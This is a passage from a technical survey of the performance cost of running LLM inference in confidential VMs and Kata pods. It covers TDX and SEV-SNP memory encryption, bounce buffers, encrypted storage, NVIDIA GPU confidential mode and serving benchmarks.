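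On one processor, TDX was 5.5–10.7% slower than bare metal and 3.0–7.0% slower than an ordinary VM. Five other models with 6–8 billion parameters had overheads of 3.1–13.1%.

The overhead depended on how much calculation the processor did for each byte it read. A processor handling many requests in a batch reads the weights once for the whole batch, so reading encrypted memory takes up a smaller share of the total time. With weights stored as 8-bit integers, the overhead fell from 9–11% for small batches to 6% or less at a batch size of 64. Longer prompts also reduced the overhead, up to about 2,048 tokens. Beyond that length, the model's stored record of earlier tokens no longer fitted well in the processor's caches, and the overhead rose again.

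Using both processors more than doubled the overhead, to 12–24%. Each processor has its own bank of memory and reaches the other's through a slower link. An operator can normally tell the hypervisor to place each part of a VM's memory in the bank next to the virtual processors that use it. Chrapek and colleagues gave TDX these instructions and found that the Linux driver ignored them. Data therefore crossed the link more often than necessary, and the hardware encrypts and checks everything that crosses it. With the 70-billion-parameter model, TDX was clearly slower than an ordinary VM with correct placement, but faster than one with no placement instructions.

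Page size also added to TDX's overhead. Larger pages let each TLB entry cover more memory. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter take up about 67,000 pages of 2 MB, but only 131 pages of 1 GB. TDX used 2 MB pages even when Chrapek and colleagues had reserved 1 GB pages for it. They estimated the effect by comparing two ordinary VMs that differed only in page size, and the one with 2 MB pages was 3.2–5.2% slower.

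Encryption may explain only part of the two-processor result. TDX was 4–10% slower than an ordinary VM that also used 2 MB pages, not much worse than on one processor. Virtualization and smaller pages caused the rest of the gap to bare metal. Chrapek and colleagues turned off a separate Intel setting that divides a single processor's memory into several regions. With it on, the overhead rose from about 5% to 42% because the driver did not support it either.

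These effects matter less for a model server with GPUs, because it keeps the weights in GPU memory. Poor memory placement could still slow the work that remains on the CPUs, since large GPU servers usually have two. The placement failure is a driver fault that newer software may have fixed, so a pod benchmark should record whether the host applied the requested placement.

### Network traffic

Network cards and disks need a bounce buffer for the same reason GPUs do. Asad and colleagues explain that on AMD machines, the unit that handles memory requests from devices checks each request against the ownership table and blocks access to the guest's private pages.

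To send a packet, the guest kernel copies it from private memory into the buffer and notifies the host, which reads it there and sends it on. For an incoming packet, the host writes to the buffer and the guest copies the contents into private memory. Confidential traffic is usually encrypted with TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS. (NVIDIA's GPU driver has separate bounce buffers.)

Misono and colleagues measured the effect of copying by sending data from the host to the guest as fast as possible. The data never left the machine, so no network card limited the speed. On the Intel server, the ordinary VM received 301.7 gigabits per second and the TDX VM 119.9, a loss of 60%. The loss on the AMD server was 21%, but the ordinary VM there received only 90.8 gigabits per second.

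In a further test, the ordinary VMs also used a bounce buffer, which separated the effect of copying from that of encryption. Their throughput fell to 130.2 gigabits per second on the Intel server and 73.6 on the AMD server, so copying alone accounted for more than 90% of the loss on both. Copying also used a lot of processor time. The ordinary AMD VM had kept its processors about 40% busy, while the SEV-SNP VM kept them fully busy and received less data. The confidential VM used about three times as much processor time per gigabit.

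These results depended on vhost, a Linux feature that moves the host's handling of network packets into its kernel. Without vhost, the SEV-SNP VM received only 17.1 gigabits per second and the TDX VM 19.7. Turning vhost on affected throughput more than the choice between an ordinary and a confidential VM.

With many small packets, VM exits reduce throughput more than copying does, because the guest often sleeps between packets. In a test with 1,460-byte packets on the Intel server, the ordinary VM received 5.5 gigabits per second. The TDX VM received only 1.0, even though its processors were idle 65% of the time, and constant polling raised this to 3.9. With SEV-SNP, throughput fell from the ordinary VM's 3.2 gigabits per second to 1.0 without polling, but reached 4.4 with it. The ordinary VM was not polling, so the 4.4 figure does not show that encryption speeds up networking.

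The following table shows how much throughput two common server programs lost in confidential VMs. Nginx served a tiny web page, and Memcached returned small values from memory. The baseline is an ordinary VM without polling, so the polling columns somewhat understate the loss.

| Test by Misono and colleagues | SEV-SNP | SEV-SNP with polling | TDX | TDX with polling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nginx with HTTPS | 10% | 4% | 31% | 10% |
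| Memcached reads, unencrypted | 34% | 14% | 57% | 11% |
| Memcached reads with TLS | 20% | 10% | −3% | 6% |

TLS reduced the relative loss in Memcached because it also slowed the ordinary VM. On the Intel server, the ordinary VM handled about a third as many reads with TLS as without it, so the network path had little effect on overall performance. A confidential pod's traffic needs encryption anyway, so the last row is the fairer comparison unless the ordinary deployment would have sent its traffic unencrypted.

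### Disk reads and encrypted storage

Disk data also passes through the bounce buffer. In Misono and colleagues' tests, average disk bandwidth was 4.6% lower with SEV-SNP and 9.7% higher with TDX, which suggests the TDX result was mostly noise. Neither test pushed the drive to its limit. Small reads and writes, issued one at a time, took 16 microseconds longer on average with SEV-SNP and 54 microseconds longer with TDX, but polling removed nearly all of the added delay.

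De Murtas and colleagues found a clearer slowdown under TDX. They implemented a test that writes and reads files in six programming languages, and it took 17–75% longer in a TDX VM than in an ordinary one. Under SEV-SNP, the results ranged from 11% faster to 12% slower. Some of their purely computational tests ran much faster in the confidential VM, possibly because of caching, so small differences in this data are weak evidence of overhead.

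More recent results suggest that confidential VMs lose more speed with fast drives. *CVM-Store* (2026), by Sommer, Misono and colleagues, tested SEV-SNP with the same model of drive that the AMD server had in the earlier study. Across several access patterns, confidential VMs reached at most 77% of an ordinary VM's read throughput and 90% of its write throughput. In a separate read test, they reached only 49%. The earlier study found a read loss of only about 9%, partly because its ordinary VM read more slowly. Its confidential VM was also faster than the one in *CVM-Store*, so differences in software or test settings must matter too. Misono and colleagues also cite another team's test with 24 local drives, in which an SEV-SNP VM completed half as many operations per second as an ordinary VM.

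Linux commonly protects data on a disk with LUKS, which encrypts every block before it leaves the guest. Plain LUKS does not reliably detect tampering, so some configurations add an integrity check. Another Linux feature, dm-verity, detects changes to read-only data without encrypting it. The table shows read speeds from Sommer and colleagues and how long it would take to read 140 GB of weights at the confidential VM's speed.

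| Protection of the data | Ordinary VM (GB/s) | Confidential VM (GB/s) | 140 GB in the confidential VM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.41 | 6.56 | 21 s |
| LUKS with AES-XTS encryption | 10.33 | 4.10 | 34 s |
| LUKS with AES-XTS and SHA-256 integrity | 5.94 | 4.11 | 34 s |
| LUKS with the newer AEGIS-128 cipher | 8.14 | 5.07 | 28 s |
| dm-verity | 3.42 | 2.53 | 55 s |

The loss in read speed depends heavily on how the ordinary VM stores its weights. When both VMs use AES-XTS and integrity checks, the confidential VM reads 31% more slowly. If the ordinary VM stores its weights unencrypted, the confidential VM reads 69% more slowly and takes 34 seconds to load them instead of about 10. The integrity check did not slow the confidential VM in this test, presumably because something else was already limiting its speed.

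When Sommer and colleagues measured ciphers in a confidential VM without any disk traffic, nearly all ran within a few percent of their speed in an ordinary VM. Encrypted disk reads are slower because the usual software copies the data, waits, and then decrypts it. Their system, CVM-Store, decrypts one piece while the drive is still delivering the next, and it decrypts straight out of the shared buffer, which avoids a separate copy. A single thread read large files at 13.0–13.3 GiB/s, or 96–99% of the drive's full speed, including encryption and integrity checks. The standard Linux file system ext4 reached only 30% with a single thread.

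CVM-Store would be awkward to use in a Kata pod today because it takes over an entire drive, needs changes to the guest kernel, and requires applications to use its own library instead of ordinary files. Reading with many threads is an easier way to improve speed. When loading a 105 GB model checkpoint in a test, ext4 came within 2.3% of CVM-Store's 11.5 GB/s. That is well above the 6.56 GB/s in the table, so a model server with a parallel loader may lose much less speed than the table suggests.

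Newer hardware could remove the bounce buffer. Asad and colleagues describe an AMD feature called Trusted I/O, which lets a device prove its identity to the guest and then access private memory directly. The processor, the device and the guest software must all support it. Sommer and colleagues note that the underlying standard is not yet widely available in commercial products, and that data stored on the drive would still need protection.

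### Kata's own storage paths

An ordinary container reads its files through the host's kernel. Kata has to make those files visible inside a VM, and *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) describes two ways to do this. The host can share a directory with the guest through virtio-fs and handle individual files, or it can attach a virtual disk that the guest mounts itself and handle only blocks.

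A confidential pod needs the second approach for any private data that does not fit in memory. In *Trust No One*, a 2025 talk on storage in Confidential Containers, Bombo describes the process for temporary files. The host creates an empty virtual disk and attaches it to the VM, and software in the guest encrypts and formats it. The guest uses the same Linux encryption and integrity layers as LUKS, so the AES-XTS and SHA-256 row above is probably the closest published estimate of the disk's speed. Bombo gave no timings, and the design for permanent storage was still undecided.

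The available measurements of Kata's storage speed are for non-confidential Kata, and the most detailed date from 2019. StackHPC, a British consultancy, tested version 1.6.2 with files on a fast network storage system. A typical sequential read by one client took 2.0 milliseconds in an ordinary container and 4.1 in Kata. With 64 clients, it took 15 milliseconds in ordinary containers and 86 in Kata, and random writes were about 90 times slower in Kata. That version used an older file-sharing system, virtio-9p, which was not designed for VMs.

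Kunwar's *Disk I/O Performance of Kata Containers*, a follow-up using Kata 1.9.1, found that virtio-fs came much closer to the disk speed of ordinary containers than the method it replaced, except for random writes. The best results relied on the guest reading files directly from the host's memory, which is unsuitable for secret files because the host would hold them in readable form. Edera's *Faster Than runc* reports a disk overhead of 12–16% for ordinary Kata, but Edera sells a competing product. None of these figures includes memory encryption or encrypted storage, so they are a poor guide to the overhead of a confidential pod.

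### Which inference jobs are exposed

Most text generation sends very little data over the network. A busy server that generates 10,000 tokens per second across all its users, and sends each one in a separate 512-byte message that is mostly formatting, would send 41 megabits per second. The confidential VMs in Misono and colleagues' bulk test received 71.9 gigabits per second with SEV-SNP and 119.9 with TDX, so the tokens would use less than 0.1% of either.

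The number of messages is a tighter constraint than the number of bytes. With 512-byte packets and no polling, the same VMs received 0.78 and 0.38 gigabits per second, or about 190,000 and 93,000 packets per second. Ten thousand messages per second would use 5% of the first limit and 11% of the second. The comparison is approximate, because the test sent packets into the guest while tokens mostly travel out of it. But this load is well below both limits, and the server could reduce it by putting several tokens in one message. The round trip took about 20 microseconds longer in a confidential VM, which no reader would notice.

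Large inputs come closer to the limits. If 100 users per second each upload 10 MB of images or video, the server receives 8 gigabits per second, which is 11% of what the SEV-SNP VM could receive and 7% of what the TDX VM could. The copying would use about 11% of the SEV-SNP guest's processor time, compared with 3 or 4% in an ordinary VM. The server also needs processor time to decode the images.

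The overhead of retrieval, in which a server looks up documents to add to a prompt, depends on where the documents are stored and how many lookups happen in sequence. Chrapek and colleagues ran a document database and three search methods entirely inside a TDX VM and measured a slowdown of 6–7%, about the same as for inference. The slowdown could be larger if the index is on disk. If a search needs 1,000 small reads, each of which must finish before the next begins, the added latency that Misono and colleagues measured would total 16 milliseconds with SEV-SNP and 54 with TDX. Polling or keeping the index in memory would eliminate most of that.

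Downloading weights moves the most data, but confidentiality slows the download only if the network is faster than the bounce buffer. At 10 gigabits per second, 140 GB takes 112 seconds in either kind of VM. On a 100-gigabit link, the SEV-SNP VM would need about 15.6 seconds at its measured limit and the ordinary VM 12.3. The TDX VM could use the full speed of that link, but on a 200-gigabit link it would take 9.3 seconds instead of 5.6. These times exclude decryption, which can easily become the bottleneck at such speeds if the loader uses only one processor core.

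## Microbenchmarks of encrypted GPU traffic

A GPU in confidential mode computes about as fast as usual. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that large matrix multiplications on an NVIDIA B300 ran at 99.8% of their normal speed, although one test of GPU memory access was 9% slower. On the older H100, *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* (Yang, Sonji and Jog, 2025) reports that GPU computations took 0.48% longer on average. Most of the overhead comes from traffic between the confidential VM and the GPU and, on larger machines, from traffic between GPUs.

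None of these tests used Kata, but the results should apply fairly well to confidential Kata pods because NVIDIA's driver does the same work there. Three of the main studies come from companies that sell confidential computing services and so have a reason to show that the overhead is manageable.

### How data and commands reach the GPU

At startup, the driver in the VM and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive encryption keys from it. Copying data to the GPU then takes four steps:

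1. A program asks CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running work on its GPUs, to copy data from the VM's private memory.
2. The CUDA library encrypts the data on the main processor, using a cipher that also detects tampering.
3. The library puts the encrypted data in a bounce buffer.
4. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the data, decrypts it in hardware and stores it in memory that the host cannot read.

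Results take the same path in reverse. The GPU encrypts them in hardware, and the main processor decrypts them in software. In an ordinary VM, the copy engine can read the program's memory directly, without the second and third steps.

The encryption also forces some operations to wait. The cipher needs a new number for every message. *PipeLLM* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the VM and the GPU each keep a counter instead of sending this number, and the counter goes up by one with every transfer. The processor therefore can't encrypt a block of data early unless it knows how many transfers will come before it.

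Programs usually request asynchronous copies to avoid waiting. The request returns immediately, and the GPU copies the data in the background. Yin and Wang found that in confidential mode the request did not return until the transfer finished. Tan and colleagues saw the same on an H100, where a request to copy 32 MB returned after 1.4 microseconds normally and 5,252 microseconds in confidential mode.

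This can slow text generation even though tokens are tiny. At the end of each step, the GPU sends the chosen tokens back to the model server. Normally the server requests this copy and prepares the next step while the GPU is still working. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) explains that in confidential mode the copy request may block the server. The GPU then finishes its step and sits idle until the server has prepared the next one.

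Commands to the GPU also need protection. Each piece of work the GPU runs is called a kernel (unrelated to the Linux kernel), and the processor tells the GPU to run one through a kernel submission. Normally, the processor writes the command to a queue in its own memory, which the GPU reads. In confidential mode, the GPU can't read the VM's private memory, and the host could tamper with a queue in shared memory.

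*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a security study of the H100, traces how NVIDIA's memory-management driver handles this. The driver encrypts its commands and puts them in a bounce buffer. A small routine already on the GPU decrypts them into protected memory and starts them, and the GPU returns an encrypted signal when the work is complete. CUDA's submission code is closed source, so Gu and colleagues could only speculate that it works similarly.

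The researchers also found that some details about commands, such as queue positions, remain readable in shared memory, and that the time a transfer takes can reveal its size. They recommend encrypting those details and either making transfer times constant or adding random variation. These changes could slow the link further, but the researchers did not measure by how much.

### Copy bandwidth

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares a TDX VM in GPU confidential mode with an ordinary VM on the same server, which has Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs. The B200 belongs to the same Blackwell generation as the B300.

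The confidential VM copied 4 KB blocks at 0.13 GB/s and 64 KB blocks at 1.86 GB/s. Each copy therefore took about 31 microseconds for the smaller block and 35 for the larger, so most of the copy time did not depend on block size. Encryption took only 3 or 4 microseconds of that time. Throughput rose to 7.2 GB/s at 1 MB and 9.6 GB/s at 64 MB, where encryption kept one processor core about 77% busy.

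Adding processor threads slowed copying to the GPU, from 10.2 GB/s with one thread to a combined 5.4 GB/s with 16. Asad and Grunseid conclude that only about one core can encrypt for each GPU at a time, but they ran this test with a single CUDA context, the working state that a program sets up on a GPU. Yin and Wang found that adding contexts raised the total speed on a B300 from 11.3 GB/s with one context to 34.2 GB/s with several processes, compared with 55.5 GB/s in normal mode. The limit therefore seems to apply to each context rather than to the whole GPU, so a program that uses only one context per GPU would still run into it.

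The speed also depends on the processor. Yang and colleagues measured 3.0 GB/s on an H100 with the processor's clock fixed at 2.1 GHz, at which one core could encrypt only 3.4 GB/s. Tan and colleagues measured 5.8 GB/s on another H100 server, and Yin and Wang measured 10.0 GB/s on an H200, a later GPU of the same generation. On the newer machines, encryption is probably not the only limit. When Yin and Wang disabled the processor's widest encryption instructions, speed fell by only 3.4%, though disabling all the cipher's special instructions cut it by 86%.

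Asad and Grunseid also report a speed of 3.5 GB/s for copies to a B200, compared with 51.6 GB/s in normal mode. They do not describe that test or explain why the speed is much lower than their 10 GB/s result.

The type of memory is one possible reason. Programs can allocate pinned memory, which the operating system does not move, so a GPU can normally read it directly. On a B300, Verma and Drean copied pinned memory at 55.7 GB/s in normal mode but only 4–11 GB/s in confidential mode. Ordinary memory fell only from 19.2 to 15.0 GB/s, which made it faster than pinned memory in confidential mode. The 51.6 GB/s baseline is close to their normal-mode figure for pinned memory, which suggests that the 3.5 GB/s test used pinned memory too.

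This explanation is uncertain because Yang and colleagues found almost no difference between the two types of memory in confidential mode. The test program may also matter. On one machine with an RTX Pro 6000, a Blackwell GPU without NVLink, Yin and Wang measured about 11.6 GB/s in one test and 5 GB/s in another. The gap between 3.5 and 10 GB/s is large enough to affect planning, since copying 140 GB of weights would take 40 seconds at the lower speed and 14 at the higher.

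### The cost of one submission

On a single B200, submitting a kernel took 3.45 microseconds in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, or 4.6 times as long. Asad and Grunseid label this a 3.5-fold overhead, which is the added time relative to normal mode. Waiting for the GPU without submitting anything took about 1.6 microseconds in both modes.

With all eight GPUs in one confidential VM, each submission took about 31 microseconds. This is probably the better figure for large pods, because NVIDIA requires a pod that uses several GPUs to take every GPU in the machine. Verma and Drean measured a rise from 7.4 to 26 microseconds on B300s. They also found that using several GPUs doubled the overhead on Blackwell but made little difference on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200.

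Submissions generally slowed less on Hopper. Yang and colleagues found that submissions took 42% longer on average across a range of H100 programs. In the worst case, a program with only ten submissions, they took 5.3 times as long. The first submission of a new kernel is much slower than later ones, and a short program has few later submissions to offset it.

The source of the extra time is less clear. Asad and Grunseid attribute it to an encrypted channel to the GPU System Processor, a small controller on the GPU, and cite Gu and colleagues in support. But Gu and colleagues found that this controller communicates only with NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver, and they could not see how CUDA submits its work. Yang and colleagues recorded the function calls during a submission and saw the VM set up shared memory and exit to the hypervisor, both of which take longer under TDX. Verma and Drean found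 that most of the delay came from setup before encryption, and expect that NVIDIA can fix it.

### From submissions to generation speed

Asad and Grunseid use the submission time to predict how much confidential mode slows text generation. A model server generates one token for every request in a batch during each step, which may require hundreds of submissions. Their model is:

Added time per step = number of submissions × 12 microseconds

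One test used vLLM, a widely used open-source model server, to run a model with 9 billion parameters on one B200 GPU. In normal mode, a batch of eight requests produced 1,772 tokens per second, or one step every 4.51 milliseconds. Each step involved an estimated 185 submissions. At an extra 12 microseconds each, these would add about 2.2 milliseconds, for a predicted step of about 6.7 milliseconds in confidential mode. The measured throughput was 1,179 tokens per second, or 6.79 milliseconds per step.

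If submissions cause the delay, combining them should remove most of it. A CUDA graph does this by recording a sequence of GPU operations and replaying it with a single submission. Asad and Grunseid wrote a program that imitates one generation step with about 181 kernels, and ran it both ways:

| How the program submitted its work | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each kernel separately | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 2.41 |
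| Everything in one CUDA graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 1.04 |

The graph saved 5% of the time in normal mode but 59% in confidential mode. A real server may not save as much. vLLM was already using CUDA graphs in the test above, but many submissions remained because it splits the graphs at every attention layer (the part of the model that relates tokens to one another).

A smaller test also supports the 15.7-microsecond figure. Combining nine kernels into one graph removed eight submissions and cut the time from 172.6 to 45.2 microseconds, a reduction of about 16 microseconds per submission removed.

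The model is less reliable as a full explanation. In the larger synthetic test, 181 submissions at 12 microseconds each would add 2.2 milliseconds, but the actual increase was 3.7. The close match for vLLM is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Asad and Grunseid got the figure of 185 by dividing the measured delay by the submission time. They say it equals the number of pieces in vLLM's graphs but show no separate count. Later in the paper, they attribute the same slowdown to the blocked copy of tokens back to the server.

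The prediction also assumes that the GPU has to wait for each submission. Yang and colleagues describe when this happens with a formula, which in simplified form is:

T = (1 − α)M + S + (1 − β)K + O

Here T is the total time, M the time spent copying, S the time spent submitting work, K the time the GPU spends running it, and O the time spent on everything else, such as allocating memory. The share of copying that overlaps with other work is α, and the share of GPU work that overlaps with submissions is β. If the GPU has long pieces of work, the CPU can submit the next ones while one runs, so slower submissions raise β and T barely changes. If the pieces are short, β is already close to 1 and any increase in S slows the whole program.

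Larger batches reduce the percentage overhead because each step takes longer. An extra 2.2 milliseconds adds 49% to a 4.5-millisecond step but only 15% to a 15-millisecond one, and some of that delay may overlap with the GPU's longer computation.

### Copies that wait for one another

Yin and Wang of Phala, a confidential computing company, studied larger batches. On a B300, throughput in confidential mode fell by 13–27% for several models under heavy load. It fell by only 1.1% when requests arrived at a low fixed rate, because the server had spare capacity.

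For a model with 27 billion parameters serving 128 requests at once, the time per output token rose from 21.5 milliseconds in normal mode to 30.2 in confidential mode. Using a profiler, Yin and Wang traced most of the slowdown to six small copies that vLLM made per step, each of which allocated new memory and then sent data to the GPU. A copy took an average of 32 microseconds in normal mode and 1,389 in confidential mode, or 44 times as long. Across 1,138 copies, the extra time came to 1.54 seconds, nearly all of the 1.56-second slowdown that the profiler recorded.

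Yin and Wang attribute this to a setup time of about 330 microseconds for every transfer, which does not fit their other data. Copies into memory that vLLM had already allocated took 31 microseconds in confidential mode, while the slow copies took more than four times the supposed setup time. Changing vLLM to reuse its memory also brought no improvement. The slow copies probably spent most of their time waiting for other transfers to finish.

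Their most effective change supports this explanation. By default, vLLM reads back the tokens from one step while it prepares the next. In confidential mode, transfers from the same context cannot overlap, so they get in each other's way. A vLLM flag, `--no-async-scheduling`, makes the server finish one step before it prepares the next. The table shows tokens per second with 128 requests at once:

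| Mode | Overlapping steps (default) | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4,522 | 4,153 |
| Confidential | 3,550 | 4,104 |

The flag recovered 554 of the 972 tokens per second lost, or 57%. With the flag on in both modes, confidential mode was only 1% slower. Most of the remaining gap to the default server comes from not overlapping steps, which also slows the server outside confidential mode.

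This also limits how much of the slowdown submissions can explain. With the flag on, confidential mode added 0.36 milliseconds per token, about as long as 30 submissions take at 12 microseconds each. A batch of 128 requests apparently gives the GPU enough work to hide most of the submission delay.

The flag may not help as much in other settings. In a later set of runs, it recovered about 22% of the loss with 128 requests and none with 512. It also made almost no difference in confidential mode on an H200. But in a test that repeatedly moved saved conversation data from the processor's memory back to the GPU, the time to first token had risen from 405 to 935 milliseconds, and the flag reduced it to 413.

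Yin and Wang also wrote a patch of about 30 lines that keeps the overlapping steps but moves the blocked copy to a separate thread. With 512 requests, it raised throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 in normal mode. This closed about half of the gap. Yin and Wang report recovering up to 92% of the gap, but 92% is the patched server's throughput as a share of normal throughput. Like most of the B300 results, this one comes from a single run, and they had to return the machine before they could repeat it.

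### When the model does not fit on the GPU

Some early results for confidential GPUs look much worse because the server had to move the model's weights during inference. Tan and colleagues served a model that needed 132 GB of memory on an H100 with 80 GB, so part of the model stayed in CPU memory and repeatedly crossed the encrypted link. Throughput fell by up to 88.2%.

PipeLLM reduced the performance loss to less than 19.6%. It predicts which weights the GPU will need next and encrypts them in advance, using predicted counter values. If a prediction is wrong, the counters no longer match, and PipeLLM has to reorder transfers, insert dummy ones or encrypt the data again. This matters less on newer GPUs. A B300 has about 267 GiB of memory, so the same model would fit with room to spare.

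Another way to handle a large model is unified memory, which lets the GPU fetch data from the processor's memory as needed. Yang and colleagues found that GPU computations using it took 189 times as long on average in confidential mode. Yang and Jog (2026), in *LÆGIS*, traced part of the slowdown to the driver, which encrypts this data at only 1.3 GB/s. They proposed hardware changes that would let the processor encrypt data early, and programs ran 2.2 times as fast on average in a simulation. A model server that keeps its weights and working data on the GPU avoids the slowdown.

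### Traffic between GPUs

When a model is split across several GPUs, they exchange results over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. In confidential mode, Blackwell GPUs encrypt this traffic but Hopper GPUs do not. Asad and Grunseid measured the effect on four B200s. The table gives their speeds in GB/s and losses recalculated from those speeds, because two of the printed percentages do not match them. An all-reduce sums the GPUs' partial results and gives each GPU the total, as tensor parallelism requires. In an all-to-all, every GPU sends different data to each of the others.

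| Operation | Normal | Confidential | Loss | Printed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read by copy engine | 9,170 | 8,070 | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Write by copy engine | 9,292 | 8,278 | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| Two-way write by copy engine | 18,471 | 16,411 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Read by GPU cores | 9,388 | 7,693 | 18.1% | 18.0% |
| Write by GPU cores | 8,591 | 7,017 | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| All-reduce | 185 | 156 | 15.7% | 10% |
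| All-to-all | 149 | 130 | 12.8% | 10% |

The first five rows appear to be totals for several pairs of GPUs. The all-reduce matters most for tensor parallelism, and its loss is about 1.5 times the printed figure.

Verma and Drean also point out that the switch chips between GPUs, which can normally add up the results themselves, cannot read the encrypted data in confidential mode on Blackwell. The GPUs must do the additions instead and send more traffic. This may be why the all-reduce lost more speed than the all-to-all.

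Short messages slow down much more than large transfers. A small write from one GPU to another took 3.7 microseconds in normal mode and 14.5 in confidential mode. Verma and Drean measured an added delay of 10–15 microseconds per exchange on Blackwell and 9–13 on Hopper, which doesn't encrypt NVLink. Most of the delay therefore comes from something other than encryption, probably how the GPU's firmware sets up each exchange.

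An 80-layer model whose GPUs exchange results twice per layer would need 160 exchanges per step. At 10 microseconds each, they would add 1.6 milliseconds if none of the delay overlapped with other work. NVLink is still far faster than the link to the VM. Yin and Wang copied data between two B300s in a confidential VM at 510 GB/s, about 45 times as fast as one context could send data to the GPU.

### Why the causes are hard to measure

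Researchers would normally settle these disagreements with detailed timings from the GPU, but confidential mode disables many of the tools that collect them because precise timings can reveal secrets. Asad and Grunseid report that CUDA's usual timer sometimes returned negative durations. NVIDIA's profiler still ran but stopped recording GPU activity.

Missing timers can also slow the server itself. Some model servers time several versions of a kernel at startup and keep the fastest, so bad timings can make them choose a slower one. Asad and Grunseid fixed this by using a different clock on the GPU.

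A debug mode restores some of the measurements but adds overhead. Asad and Grunseid used it only to see which steps took the most time, and measured throughput in separate runs. Yang and colleagues used a similar developer mode for their H100 tests, so their timings may not exactly match a production system's.

Without these tools, a study may find a slowdown but be unable to explain it. Wang and colleagues measured a performance gap on an H100 but left the timing of transfers, GPU work and queues to future research. Yin and Wang inferred their 330-microsecond setup time from measurements inside the VM. It is hard to tell from such measurements whether a copy is slow or waiting in a queue.

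Leftover state from an earlier test can also distort the results. One of Asad and Grunseid's first runs showed a 16% loss for a workload whose actual loss was 2%, because earlier programs had left the GPU in a bad state. They restarted the system before each of their published measurements.

### Direct device assignment

AMD's Trusted I/O would remove the need for bounce buffers. Like Intel's equivalent, TDX Connect, it relies on the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) standard. Gu and colleagues explain that hardware at both ends encrypts the traffic between the VM and the GPU, so the CPU no longer has to do this in software.

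This should bring copy speeds much closer to normal and let transfers run in the background again. It may also shorten submissions, depending on how much of their delay comes from the bounce buffer. It would probably not remove the fixed delay between GPUs, which has a different cause.

Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added the first support for encrypting the link and authenticating devices, with more planned for later versions. But according to the release notes for NVIDIA's version 590 driver, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs still supported only bounce buffers. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their B200 system.

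## Serving benchmarks on one GPU

Tests of a complete model server on one GPU measure how much these delays slow real requests, without the extra traffic between multiple GPUs. Published throughput losses range from roughly zero to about 40%. Much of that variation comes from the server software, especially whether it has to wait for each step's tokens to return from the GPU. Model size and server load explain much of the rest.

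None of these tests used Kata, and they all compared VMs with other VMs. The losses should still carry over to confidential Kata pods, which would run the same server software and GPU driver.

### Losses on a common scale

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first such benchmarks, with average losses below 9%. Later results vary far more. *An Empirical Study of LLM Serving in Confidential GPUs* (Park and Thans, 2026) reports much larger losses with SGLang, an open-source model server, than with vLLM. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of a server that kept replacing the model on its GPU.

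The table below gives every result as a percentage loss from the non-confidential throughput. Several teams divided by the confidential throughput instead, so their published percentages are higher. For example, the gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% that Wang and colleagues report become losses of 15.0% and 17.5%.

Two of the conversions depend on assumptions about how the overhead was calculated. Schambach and colleagues report a throughput overhead of 35.0–62.8% and an increase in time per output token of 35.2–73.9%. If throughput had really fallen by 62.8%, each token would have taken about 169% longer, so they almost certainly divided the drop by confidential throughput rather than normal throughput. Park and Thans report an overhead above 150% for one test, which is impossible as a share of normal throughput. The table assumes that they divided by confidential throughput in their other tests too.

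| Source | Hardware | Server and model | Load | Baseline | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 NVL | vLLM 0.5.4, 8 and 14 billion parameters | One request | Protection off | 4.6–6.9% |
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 NVL | Same | Maximum | Protection off | 2.3–3.2% |
| Zhu and colleagues | H200 NVL | Same | One request or maximum | Protection off | 6.2–8.8% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 NVL, SEV-SNP | vLLM 0.8.5, 7 billion | Several batch sizes and prompt lengths | Ordinary VM | 4.4–7.5% |
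| Wang and colleagues | H100, TDX | Server not named, 7 and 30 billion | More requests than the server could handle | Ordinary VM | 15.0–17.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, TDX | Same | Closed loop | Ordinary VM | 10.3–16.8% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 NVL, TDX | TensorRT-LLM 0.17, 8 billion | 1–64 requests | Ordinary VM | 26–39% |
| Park and Thans | SEV and TDX machines | vLLM, several models | Offline batches | Protection off | 1–12% |
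| Park and Thans | SEV and TDX machines | SGLang, several models | Offline batches | Protection off | 3–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, TDX | vLLM 0.22, 9 billion | 8 requests | Ordinary VM | 33.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, TDX | SGLang 0.5.13, 8 billion | 16–64 requests | Ordinary VM | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, TDX | SGLang 0.5.13 without overlap, 120 billion | 16–64 requests | Ordinary VM | 1.7–2.8% |
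| Asad and Grunseid | B200, TDX | Patched SGLang, 72 billion | 1–32 requests | Ordinary VM | Under 1% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | H100 | Custom server, three models of 7–8 billion | Frequent model swaps | Protection off | 31–41% |

### Small losses in the first Hopper tests

Zhu and colleagues drew their prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. On the H100, a model with 8 billion parameters lost 6.9% of its speed when it served one request at a time and 3.2% when the server ran as many requests together as it could. A 14-billion-parameter model lost 4.6% and 2.3% in the same two tests. Losses were higher on the H200, where the 14-billion-parameter model lost slightly more speed under full load than with a single request.

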